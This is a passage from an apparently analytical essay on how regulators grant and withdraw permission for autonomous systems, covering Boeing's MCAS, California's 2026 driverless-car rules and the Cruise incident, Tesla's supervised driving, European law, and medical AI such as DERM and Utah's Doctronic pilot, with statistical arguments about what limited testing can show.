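Boeing came close to finding this problem in June 2016, when MCAS kept countering a test pilot's trim inputs. An engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague did not think so, but said that a pilot fighting MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". At a meeting two days later, Boeing staff decided that false sensor readings did not call for a redesign. In December 2018, Boeing told the FAA that it had judged repeated activation to be no worse than a single activation. It had recorded its reasons in an email rather than in the formal certification documents.

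Boeing had already built a more cautious MCAS for the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker. That version moved the stabiliser only once per activation, had less power and used at least two sensors. The pilot could turn it off by pulling back on the stick.

### Two crashes and a redesign

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 caused MCAS to activate more than 20 times in about six minutes. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency order on the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, without mentioning MCAS.

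On 10 March 2019, MCAS activated four times on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died. The crew had switched off the stabiliser's motor, but the force of the air made the manual trim wheel hard to turn, and they switched the motor back on.

The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later. It said it acted once satellite data and wreckage indicated a link between the crashes. The House committee points out that every other aviation authority had acted sooner.

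Before letting the aircraft return to service, the FAA required changes to each part of MCAS's authority. MCAS now uses both sensors, so a false reading from one should no longer activate it. After acting once, it cannot act again until the angle of attack has returned to a low value, and it must stop while the elevators can still control pitch. The FAA also required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure.

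This last requirement removed the need for the four-second assumption. This was better than looking for a more accurate number. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee later alleged that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times during recertification. If so, those tests are poor evidence, but the new design relies on them much less than the old one would have.

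| Question | MCAS before the crashes |
|---|---|
| Who makes the finding? | The FAA, with Boeing employees acting for it on much of the work |
| Who grants the permission? | Boeing's programme leaders approved the greater authority; the FAA certified the aircraft with it |
| What evidence links the two? | A hazard rating based on a four-second response |
| What happens when the system or its use changes? | Boeing revised internal sheets but left some certification documents out of date |
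| Who can withdraw the permission? | Aviation authorities, by grounding the aircraft |

### How much the missing reassessment mattered

A reassessment that kept the assumed four-second reaction time might well have approved the stronger MCAS. After the first crash, an FAA office reviewed how the agency had certified MCAS, and its draft report found that Boeing had complied with the requirements. The House committee took the draft to imply that the assumptions about reaction time were faulty. FAA managers were still reviewing the draft when the second aircraft crashed.

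The Joint Authorities Technical Review was more hopeful about what an earlier review could have achieved. Its members believed that FAA specialists who knew the details would probably have demanded a separate analysis, which would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevators. So reopening the assessment would have helped if the reviewers were free to question Boeing's assumptions as well as its calculations.

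Poor design contributed at least as much to the crashes as the added authority. The system already relied on a single sensor before March 2016, and a Boeing engineer had asked about this in December 2015. Comparing the two sensors would probably have prevented both crashes, even with the larger authority. But the original limits would probably have prevented them too, since a false reading in a normal climb would not have met the g-force condition.

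Accounts differ on whether Boeing concealed information about MCAS. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system, because calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed to the plan. The House committee regards the plan as a strategy to avoid scrutiny. Boeing responds that its staff repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and described it as new, and that FAA personnel saw the expanded version in flight tests.

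Both accounts can be largely true. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's information reached disconnected groups in fragments, and that the certification documents would not have made the limits of MCAS's authority clear to FAA engineers. The House committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot who asked for the change to the manual knew about the redesign. Boeing has found no record of sending the FAA the sheets with the ten-second result, and no rule specifically required Boeing to send them.

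Boeing's own managers were also poorly informed, which hiding information from the FAA can't explain. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the House committee that when he approved MCAS he did not know that it relied on one sensor, could activate repeatedly, or had produced the ten-second result.

By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently, though it did not consider delegation itself unsafe. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

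The House committee took two crashes of a compliant aircraft as proof that the rules themselves were inadequate. The rule on changed products supports this view, because it focuses on the altered parts of an older design and the areas they affect, and does not require an analysis of every interaction across the whole aircraft, including its crew. The inspector general recommended that the FAA update this rule and still lists the recommendation as open.

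## Driverless cars in California: permits that follow miles and a safety case

California's rules for driverless cars list the changes for which a manufacturer needs a new approval. The list is meant to prevent what happened with MCAS, when Boeing quadrupled the system's authority without fully redoing the safety assessment. Driving on public roads and carrying passengers also require separate permissions from different agencies.

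The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits to test and deploy the cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses passenger services. According to CalChamber's *State OKs Pilot Program to Test Driverless Rides* (2021), companies that want to carry the public must first have a DMV permit and then get one from the CPUC. Under the DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a DMV permit does not replace any other licence that a company's operations may need.

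### From federal standards to paying passengers

Before it applies for any permit, the manufacturer itself certifies that the car meets federal safety standards. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, does not approve new models in advance. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, so meeting them is little evidence of how well the software drives. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the manufacturer to certify that its automated driving system meets the federal standards, "if any", for the model year.

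The second claim is the car's level of automation, on a scale from 0 to 5 published by the engineering body SAE International. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a person has to watch the road constantly. A Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions and relies on a person to take over when alerted. A Level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop without help but also works only in certain conditions, and a Level 5 car has no such limits. The level describes how the car and the person are supposed to divide the work, so a Level 4 car can still drive badly.

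| Layer | Who decides | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal standards | Manufacturer | The equipment complies | How well the system drives |
| Automation level | Manufacturer | Who is meant to do the driving | Whether the system does it safely |
| Testing with a driver | DMV | A trained person may supervise the system on public roads | How it would do alone |
| Driverless testing | DMV | The driver's seat may be empty, in stated conditions | Whether the company may charge for rides or sell the car |
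| Deployment | DMV | The DMV is satisfied that the risk is not unreasonable | Whether the company may run a passenger service |
| Passenger service | CPUC | The company may carry the public on stated terms | How well the system drives, which is the DMV's concern |

The CPUC attaches its own conditions. In its guidance, it asks companies for quarterly reports and, if there is no driver, a plan for protecting passengers. Its permits can also be narrow. In June 2022 the CPUC gave Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, the first permit for paid rides without a driver. The permit covered 30 cars on certain San Francisco streets, from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., at up to 30 mph and never in heavy rain or fog.

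### The rules of April 2026

California's DMV adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says a manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy driverless cars. Each testing phase requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for those weighing 10,001 pounds or more. According to *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, no other state requires a specific number of miles.

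The miles must cover the system's operational design domain, the roads, weather, hours and other conditions in which the manufacturer designed it to work. Truck manufacturers can log up to 400,000 of each 500,000 miles in other states if they supply the same reports California would require.

The manufacturer must also describe its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its intended use and setting. The description covers 14 areas. Ten apply to every application: the intended use, system design, integration with the vehicle, testing, communication with people, safety management, fleet maintenance, incident response, what happens after a crash, and cybersecurity. Applications for driverless operation must also cover the operational design domain, remote assistance, dealings with police and fire crews, and misuse by passengers.

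This goes well beyond the 2018 rules. PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018) reported that those rules had the manufacturer certify that it had tested the vehicle and was satisfied that it was safe. The manufacturer must still certify this, but must now also give reasons. Federal safety self-assessments, by contrast, remain voluntary, and the law firm Covington notes that NHTSA neither approves nor comments on them.

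The DMV doesn't see all the evidence behind a safety case. It explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it wants to know how the evidence supports the argument, but that the full evidence may be too technical and voluminous to submit. It names no standard that every safety case must follow, because no single one exists for these systems. The DMV can ask for more information and consult outside experts. But its reviewers start with the evidence the manufacturer selects, and the FAA had trouble judging MCAS from selected documents.

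The DMV can approve deployment only if it is satisfied that the system does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. If it is satisfied and the paperwork is complete, it must issue the permit. Covington points out that the rules never define "unreasonable risk", which gives the DMV a lot of discretion. They don't specify whether to compare the system with an average driver, a sober and attentive one, or the best robotaxi already on the road. The ETOPS limits on engine shutdowns are crude, but an aircraft manufacturer can work out whether it has met them.

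After approval, a manufacturer must go back to the DMV before it does any of seven things:

- changes the automation level
- adds a type of road
- raises the top speed by more than 15 mph
- adds a geographic area
- removes a restriction, such as one on fog
- adds a make or model of vehicle
- changes the days or hours of operation

Such a change normally requires an updated safety case and another 25,000 test miles for a light vehicle, or 250,000 for a heavy one. The manufacturer can't put the change into service until the DMV approves it.

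The list would have covered the refund manager's changes, which expanded the agent's job and removed its supervisor. It might not have covered Boeing's, because it doesn't include new versions of the driving software. The DMV can suspend a permit immediately if a manufacturer deploys undisclosed autonomous functions, but rewriting an existing function could change how the car behaves without adding a function. The speed allowance is also generous. An increase from 35 to 50 mph doubles the energy of a crash but doesn't trigger a new approval by itself.

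When something goes wrong, the DMV can now restrict a permit instead of suspending it. It can reduce the fleet, limit where, when, how fast and in what weather the cars operate, or require a person in the car again. If it finds an imminent hazard, it can impose these restrictions immediately. The manufacturer gets a restriction lifted by showing that it has fixed the problem.

| Question | Driverless cars in California |
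|---|---|
| Who makes the finding? | The DMV, from the manufacturer's certifications, test data and safety case |
| Who grants the permission? | The DMV for use on public roads; the CPUC for passenger service |
| What evidence links the two? | 50,000 miles in each testing phase, crash and failure reports, and a safety case |
| What happens when the system or its use changes? | Seven kinds of change need approval; a software update alone is not one of them |
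| Who can withdraw the permission? | Each agency can withdraw its own; the DMV can also restrict a permit |

### What 50,000 miles can show

Ten cars driving 100 miles a day would finish a 50,000-mile phase in 50 days. By the 3/n rule, if a given event never happened in those miles, the 95% upper bound on its rate would be 3/50,000, or about one in 16,700 miles. That is useful for everyday faults, such as a tendency to freeze at junctions every 5,000 miles, which the phase would very probably reveal.

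Crashes are much rarer. American police record about six million a year over roughly 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or one per 530,000 miles. A car that crashed ten times as often would have one crash per 53,000 miles on average. Its chance of finishing the phase without one would be

e^(−50,000/53,000) ≈ 0.39

so nearly two in five such cars would have a clean record. For deaths, the test is close to worthless. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles. A car a hundred times as deadly would kill someone about once in a million miles, and its chance of completing 50,000 miles without a death would be

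e^(−50,000/1,000,000) ≈ 0.95

A driverless truck must complete a million miles over both phases. Even over that distance, a truck that averages one incident per million miles would have a 37% chance of recording none.

To bring the upper bound down to one death per 100 million miles, a manufacturer would need 300 million miles without a death, which is 6,000 times the mileage of a light-vehicle phase. The ten cars would take more than 800 years to drive that far. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 474 million miles.

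It takes far longer to show that a system is slightly safer than people. Suppose its true death rate is 20% below the human one, and measure the distance N in units of 100 million miles. Human drivers would cause about N deaths over that distance and the system about 0.8N, so the gap is 0.2N. The system's count will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.8N). For 95% confidence, the gap has to be at least 1.645 times as large as that:

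0.2N = 1.645 × √(0.8N)

This gives N ≈ 54, or 5.4 billion miles. If the system were only 5% safer, the result would be about 103 billion miles. Even then, the system would have only about an even chance of passing, so a dependable test would need more miles. Sidley quotes a summary of earlier research that put the requirement at hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions.

California's mileage threshold is weaker evidence than these figures suggest, because it does not specify how well the vehicles must perform over that distance. A manufacturer can meet it despite several crashes. The DMV then reads the reports and decides what they mean.

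The first 50,000 miles have the same problem as the refund agent's test with a clerk. A test driver sits behind the wheel and takes over when the car is about to do something dangerous, so a clean record may be partly due to the driver. California used to collect reports of every such "disengagement". The DMV dropped the reports in April because many disengagements were routine or cautious, and it concluded that the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. Manufacturers now report only takeovers made because a malfunction or degradation kept the system from driving reliably.

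The DMV was right that the old figures rewarded companies whose drivers hesitated to intervene. But the new definition could miss the most informative cases. If every part works normally and the car misjudges a cyclist's speed, a manufacturer might decide that nothing malfunctioned. A better measure would use simulation to estimate what would have happened without each intervention. The second phase avoids the problem because nobody is in the driver's seat, so its 50,000 miles deserve more weight than the first phase's miles.

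### The case for staged exposure

A defender of the rules could accept this arithmetic and reply that nobody meant the miles to prove safety on their own. The miles catch common faults, while the safety case deals with rare ones. Engineers can test how a car responds to a child running out from behind a van by staging it on a test track, or simulating it thousands of times with different speeds and lighting, without waiting for it to happen on the road. ETOPS regulators accepted similar reasoning when they approved new engines after 3,000 simulated flights.

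The safety case is only as good as its list of dangers, though. California asks manufacturers to explain how their testing covers unsafe situations they haven't yet identified as well as those they have. The request is sensible, but no one can fully check the answer in advance.

A small fleet also limits the harm from whatever the safety case missed. Suppose a system is ten times as deadly as human drivers, with one death per 10 million miles, and each car drives 100 miles a day. A fleet of 30, the size of Cruise's first, would cause a death about once every nine years, while a fleet of 5,000 would cause one every 20 days. Starting small gives regulators time to learn from minor crashes, hard braking and cars that get stuck, which happen much more often than deaths and which manufacturers have to report.

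Fleet growth isn't among the seven changes that need approval, though I would expect rules built on this reasoning to control how fast a fleet can grow. The safety case may give the expected fleet size, and the DMV can cut a fleet after finding a problem, but neither requires a company to qualify for each increase. The Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) set limits in advance when it approved three companies to carry paying passengers in and around Las Vegas. Tesla may run up to 5,000 driverless cars in its first 12 months, and Waymo and Aviari up to 1,000 each.

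Large operators eventually build up a driving record that can replace some of the argument in their safety case. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had reported about 127 million miles without a driver by September 2025, enough for useful comparisons of injuries. *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the CPUC let Waymo expand in the Bay Area and Los Angeles and enter Sacramento and San Diego. A newcomer with 100,000 miles has to rely on its safety case for nearly everything Waymo can now measure.

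### Cruise

The CPUC created its paid programmes in 2020 (CPUC, 2020), and in February 2022 it let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides with a safety driver on board. Both had previously carried passengers only as a test, without fares (CPUC, 2022). According to CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*, the commission approved paid driverless service in San Francisco for both companies on 10 August 2023. They could now operate throughout the city at any hour, although city officials had complained that driverless cars were obstructing fire crews.

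A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated, and Cruise agreed.

On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The car braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the car then began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

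Pulling over is normally the right response to a crash. Under California's deployment rules, manufacturers describe how a failing car would move out of traffic where practicable, and a reviewer could have approved Cruise's description without noticing that the manoeuvre was deadly with a person under the car. More test miles probably wouldn't have revealed the danger. When Cruise recalled 950 cars that November, it estimated that a similar crash might occur once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the higher rate, 50,000 miles of testing would have a 0.5% chance of including such a crash.

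Cruise lost its permits largely because of what it told the authorities. The day after the crash, its staff showed DMV officials a video at a meeting. The DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video. A law firm Cruise hired later found that staff had tried to play the full version over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had given NHTSA a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

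On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing with immediate effect, after finding that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The CPUC suspended the passenger service the same day, and its *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* lists a Cruise permit as suspended. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in 2024.

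The layers worked fairly well when autonomy had to be withdrawn. The DMV stopped Cruise from running cars without a driver but left its permit to test with one, so the company could keep developing the system. The manufacturer's certification to federal standards played no part, since nobody doubted equipment such as the brakes. The approval stage was weaker, because the CPUC expanded the service less than eight weeks before the crash, and neither agency could have discovered this particular fault except through Cruise.

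The 2026 rules address some of these problems. The DMV can still immediately suspend a manufacturer's permit for misrepresenting safety information, and it can now also suspend a permit if the manufacturer fails to answer its questions about an incident. It can also reduce a company's fleet without the company's agreement. A manufacturer could still mislead the DMV for a while by describing a crash selectively, particularly if no other agency has the video.

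### Tesla and the driver-assistance boundary

Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which it classes as Level 2. The car can handle most of a journey, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. California requires permits only for Level 3 and above, so Tesla's customers can use the system there even though Tesla has no permit to deploy a driverless car in the state.

The same boundary applies to Tesla's ride service. Tesla was not on the CPUC's list of autonomous vehicle permits in early December 2026, according to *特斯拉没进加州自动驾驶许可名单，还能跑机场吗？* (洗车日, 2026), an article on the Chinese site Sina Finance. The company carried passengers in the Bay Area under an ordinary charter permit, the kind a limousine company holds, with a human in every car. The article is labeled as AI-written, so its details deserve some caution. It also describes a new CPUC decision that makes airport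 trips easier for companies with driverless permits. Tesla gains little from this, since its cars count as chauffeured and could already serve airports that admitted them.

California DMV's *Proposed Regulatory Text Article 3.8* strikes out the earlier definition of an autonomous vehicle, which expressly excluded driver assistance that needs a person's control or monitoring. The new definition covers vehicles that can drive without monitoring, or that their makers designed with that goal. The DMV can use any relevant information to decide whether a car qualifies, including the manufacturer's demonstrations, other regulators' reports and the press, so it isn't bound by Tesla's own label.

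This matters in practice because Nevada has authorised Tesla to run fully autonomous cars. Digital Journal's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026) reports that the company's two-seat Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, is already in service in some US cities. If Tesla's supervised cars in California run much the same software, readers may reasonably ask why they don't count as capable of driving alone.

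I think Tesla has the better reading of the rule, at least for now. The DMV's test concerns how a feature works when someone engages it, so a feature that requires constant supervision is Level 2 even if a similar one in Las Vegas is Level 4. Capability alone doesn't create an autonomy grant. The DMV would have a stronger argument if Tesla stopped enforcing supervision or told buyers they could look away.

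But the boundary makes safety depend heavily on the driver. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 5,000 miles and the driver catches 99% of them. One mistake gets through every 500,000 miles. Now suppose an update makes the software ten times better, so that it errs every 50,000 miles, but the driver gets bored and catches only 90%. One mistake still gets through every 500,000 miles. The car is no safer than before the update, and it has been driving itself much of the time without the safety case or test miles that a driverless car would need.

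California has addressed part of this problem through its advertising rules. In December 2025 the DMV found that Tesla had misled buyers with the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. Tesla changed its marketing and avoided a suspension of its sales in the state. More accurate names should help drivers understand what they must do, but they don't help drivers stay alert.

### Germany and Britain

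International rules for driverless vehicles are starting to resemble California's. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first such regulation in June 2026. Like California's rules, the regulation relies on a safety case, along with a review of how the manufacturer manages safety. Countries must still decide in national law where the vehicles may operate and who is responsible for them.

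Under Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving, the Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle, and an authority under state law approves the area where its owner wants to use it. An approved vehicle still can't run without a driver in an area that hasn't been approved. The owner also needs a technical supervisor who can switch the vehicle off or authorise a manoeuvre remotely. In California, the DMV judges the vehicle and the area together, and the manufacturer only has to notify local authorities in writing. San Francisco's objections to Cruise would have had more force under the German system, although a state authority could have overruled a city there too.

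Britain approves the vehicle separately from the company that runs it. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally, and a named company is responsible for how it drives. If nobody on board is responsible for the driving, a licensed operator has to oversee the journey and deal with problems. Passenger services can apply for a further permit. The Act's safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a standard of comparison that California lacks. This is more demanding than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who drive drunk or fall asleep. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

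### Challenges in court and in Congress

The new rules faced a lawsuit over trucks within four months. California had barred heavy driverless vehicles until April, though Mishra (2026) notes that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill against driverless trucks in 2023. In August 2026 the DMV gave Aurora and Kodiak the first permits to test heavy trucks. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that the permits came days after the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sued to have the rules repealed. *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that testing is going ahead despite the suit.

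In their Alameda County lawsuit, the Teamsters argue that the DMV skipped a legally required study of economic effects and paid too little attention to the safety of other road users, according to *自动驾驶卡车获准在加州高速公路测试 两大公司率先获批* (铅笔如有神助, 2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. The first argument concerns how the agency made its rules, so it could succeed, and a permit could fail, even if the trucks drive perfectly.

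Federal law could restrict the rules in other ways. Covington suggests that some of California's design requirements, such as a cabin light that shows when the system is driving, may regulate matters that belong to NHTSA. The SELF-DRIVE Act, which was before Congress when Sidley wrote in May 2026, would stop states from restricting the introduction of an automated driving system for which the manufacturer had developed a safety case. Sidley considered the bill's prospects uncertain and expected difficult questions about what powers the states would keep. California requires a manufacturer to defend its safety case before getting a permit, but under the bill, simply having a safety case could be enough to keep the state from refusing.

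## Medical AI: approval of the device and permission to decide without a doctor

Regulators approve a medical device for an intended use, and hospitals, health services and professional boards then decide who uses it and whether a doctor checks its output. The same software can therefore be used without a doctor's review in one clinic and with it in another, just as two airlines can fly the same aircraft under different limits on diversion time.

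DERM, which assesses images of skin lesions, is certified in Europe to decide without a doctor, though a hospital can still have a doctor check its decisions. Utah, by contrast, let an AI service called Doctronic renew prescriptions although the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, had not authorised it.

### What a device's mark covers

A medical device needs a CE mark before a company can sell it in the EU. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent organisation called a notified body first examines the manufacturer's evidence. EU law puts most diagnostic software in Class IIa. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious decline in health or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Class III software faces the strictest examination, but its class does not indicate how accurate it is.

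The United States has handled skin-lesion devices differently. FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* moved them from the agency's highest risk class to the middle one and renamed them as aids for physicians trained in diagnosing and managing skin cancer. The definition now includes the doctor, so software that told patients on its own that they had no cancer would not fit it.

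In the United States, a manufacturer can market a device only for its intended use, but doctors can generally use it for other purposes on their own judgement.

### DERM

DERM is AI software made by the British company Skin Analytics. NICE, which advises the National Health Service in England on which treatments and technologies to use, describes DERM's intended use in *Digital technologies for the detection of melanoma* as the screening, triage and assessment of lesions that might be skin cancer. Skin Analytics announced in *DERM makes medical history as world's first autonomous skin cancer detection system* that DERM had received a Class III CE mark and was the first AI legally authorised to make clinical decisions on skin cancer without oversight.

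Skin Analytics' *Regulatory Certification* dates that announcement to February 2025 and lists a British mark in the lower Class IIa. British device rules still derive from older European law, so the lower class doesn't mean that DERM is safer there. In May 2025 NICE recommended DERM for early use in the NHS while the company gathered more evidence. This is closer to a permission than the CE mark is, but it is provisional, and each hospital still has to decide where DERM fits among its clinics and staff.

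The company reports that DERM is 99.8% accurate in ruling out cancer. Medical Brief's *First AI skin cancer detector approved in Europe* gives 98.9% for dermatologists. These figures seem to mean that two of every 1,000 lesions DERM clears are cancers, compared with 11 of every 1,000 that dermatologists clear.

This measure depends heavily on who gets tested. If 1% of lesions are cancers, clearing every lesion without examining it would be 99% accurate. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that a test catches, doesn't have this problem. The table uses invented figures for software that clears 40% of harmless lesions.

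| Setting | Cancers in 10,000 lesions | Sensitivity | Cancers cleared by mistake | Cleared lesions that are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist clinic | 600 | 98% | 12 | 99.68% |
| Pharmacy | 100 | 98% | 2 | 99.95% |
| Pharmacy with poorer images | 100 | 90% | 10 | 99.75% |

In the last row, the software misses a share of cancers five times as large as in the clinic, yet its accuracy in ruling out cancer looks slightly better. This could matter for DERM Zero, a newer version that works on an ordinary smartphone. HospiMedica's *CE-Marked Smartphone AI Enables Autonomous Skin Cancer Assessment at Point of Care* (2026) reports that DERM Zero also has a Class III mark and that Skin Analytics is aiming it at primary care, pharmacies and other community settings. A health service that wants to use it in those settings should ask for its sensitivity there.

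*Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, a poster whose authors all worked for Skin Analytics, reports that DERM's sensitivity in ordinary use ranged from 94.6% to 98.1% for five types of lesion, with margins of error of about one percentage point or less. These results are good but may be somewhat too high. Doctors seldom biopsy a lesion that looks harmless, so a cancer that both DERM and the clinic missed may not be counted until the patient comes back.

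### The price of a second reading

Suppose a hospital has a dermatologist read every lesion that DERM clears. If DERM is right about 99.8% of them, the dermatologist would read 500 cases for each cancer DERM missed. At two minutes per case, that is nearly 17 hours of work. The dermatologist won't catch all of these cancers, since some will be hard for anyone to see. If the dermatologist catches half, finding one takes 1,000 readings and more than 33 hours. If the dermatologist also wrongly recalls 5% of the harmless cases, about 50 patients with harmless lesions come back for each cancer found.

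Whether a second reading by a dermatologist is worthwhile depends on what else the dermatologist could do with the time. Medical Brief reports that urgent British referrals for skin cancer rose by 170% in a decade, and that 11% of urgent patients wait more than a month for an assessment. Some waiting patients have cancer, so a second reading could easily do more harm than good if it delays their assessment. A hospital with short queues might reasonably keep the second reading.

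The second reading also shows how often DERM is wrong. Without it, the hospital learns of a missed cancer only if the patient comes back, and the patient may go somewhere else. Reading a random sample is less work but not very informative. A sample of 500 cleared lesions would contain one cancer on average at the reported rate and two if the rate had doubled, a difference too small to detect reliably. Cancer registries would be more informative because they record later diagnoses wherever the patient goes.

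ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has a Class IIb CE mark for reporting chest X-rays without a radiologist, but only when it has high confidence that there is no abnormality. Radiologists read the rest. How much work this saves them depends on how many X-rays qualify. If 30 in 100 are normal and the software is confident about a third of those, radiologists still read 90. A hospital that also has a radiologist sign the other ten reports saves little work, even though the CE mark would allow it to send them out unread.

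### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend the enforcement of certain laws so that a company can try out a new product. In October 2025, it signed an agreement with Doctronic and the state's licensing division. The agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. The prescription renewal service opened in January 2026. Utah residents pay $4 for a renewal, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

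The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all three parties signed despite its title, lets Doctronic's AI authorise prescription renewals. The licensing division agrees not to take action over unlicensed practice as long as the company keeps to the terms. The division also won't discipline a Doctronic physician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI decided.

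Utah's agreement grants a permission but states that this is not a finding about the technology, since it "does not constitute an endorsement or approval." The flight manual of an ETOPS aircraft has the opposite disclaimer, recording a finding and stating that it is not a permission.

To get a renewal, patients prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or its label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national pharmacy record. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness, blood tests and whether the drug is still working. If the answers fit its guidelines, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy, labelled as coming from an AI. Otherwise, it passes the case to a physician. The patient or pharmacist can also ask for a physician.

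The list has 192 entries, including melatonin, vitamin E, antidepressants, contraceptives, heart drugs and blood thinners. The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't handle controlled substances, start a new drug or change a dose, and patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

Physician review falls away in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | What Doctronic measures |
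|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it | AI approval rate, agreement with physicians, technical success |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | Also how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Also patient satisfaction and speed |

The agreement sets no pass mark for any of these measures. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) adds that Doctronic must show "consistent safety" before phase two, but it gives no number either. Officials can stop the company from advancing if they dislike the results, but the contract alone would let the AI advance even if physicians had disagreed with it in 50 of 250 cases. The conditions for advancing need to include a required result as well as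 a number of cases. The approval rate is also an odd measure of safety, because careless software would score well on it.

Accounts of the sample sizes differ. Nonalgorithmic reports that physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines and then the next 1,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a 10% sample. The agreement specifies 250 patients in total and a full review in phase two.

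Phase one would cover 250 patients if the figure of 250 is a total, but 2,250 requests if it applies to each group and the groups are the nine classes on the drug list. The count also depends on whether it includes requests that the AI passes to a physician. Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September, an average of 257 per class, but the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, an average of under 67 per class.

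### What 250 renewals without a serious error would show

Take the more cautious version, and suppose that physicians review 250 renewals in one class and find no serious error. By the 3/n rule, the rate could still be as high as

3/250 = 1.2%

If patients renew 10,000 prescriptions in that class each year, up to about 120 serious errors a year would be consistent with the perfect record. A further 1,000 clean reviews in phase two would lower the bound to 0.24%, or 24 errors a year.

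The bound covers the class as a whole, not each drug in it. The blood-thinner class contains five drugs, including aspirin and the much less common ticagrelor. If ticagrelor makes up 2% of requests, physicians would see it five times in 250 requests, and five renewals without an error can't rule out an error rate of 45% for that drug.

Rare interactions are harder still. Suppose a dangerous combination of drugs turns up in one request in 2,000. The chance that 250 requests don't include it even once is

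(1 − 1/2,000)²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.88

so the review would most likely show nothing about how the AI handles it. After 1,250 requests the chance is still 54%. It would take about 6,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing the combination once, and once is not enough. To show that the AI misses it less than 5% of the time, reviewers would need 59 examples without a miss, which would take about 118,000 requests. To get the figure below 1% would take about 600,000.

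Phase three would be slow to correct the problem. If the AI missed one in five of these combinations, one request in 10,000 would lead to a dangerous renewal. At 1,000 requests a month, there would be a dangerous renewal about every ten months, and a random 10% sample would include one about every eight years.

Testers can simulate these cases instead of waiting for them to arrive. They can invent 300 patients who take the dangerous combination, vary how the patients describe their medicines, and count how many the AI catches. Someone has to think of the interaction first, but pharmacists already have long lists of them.

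### What the state has reported

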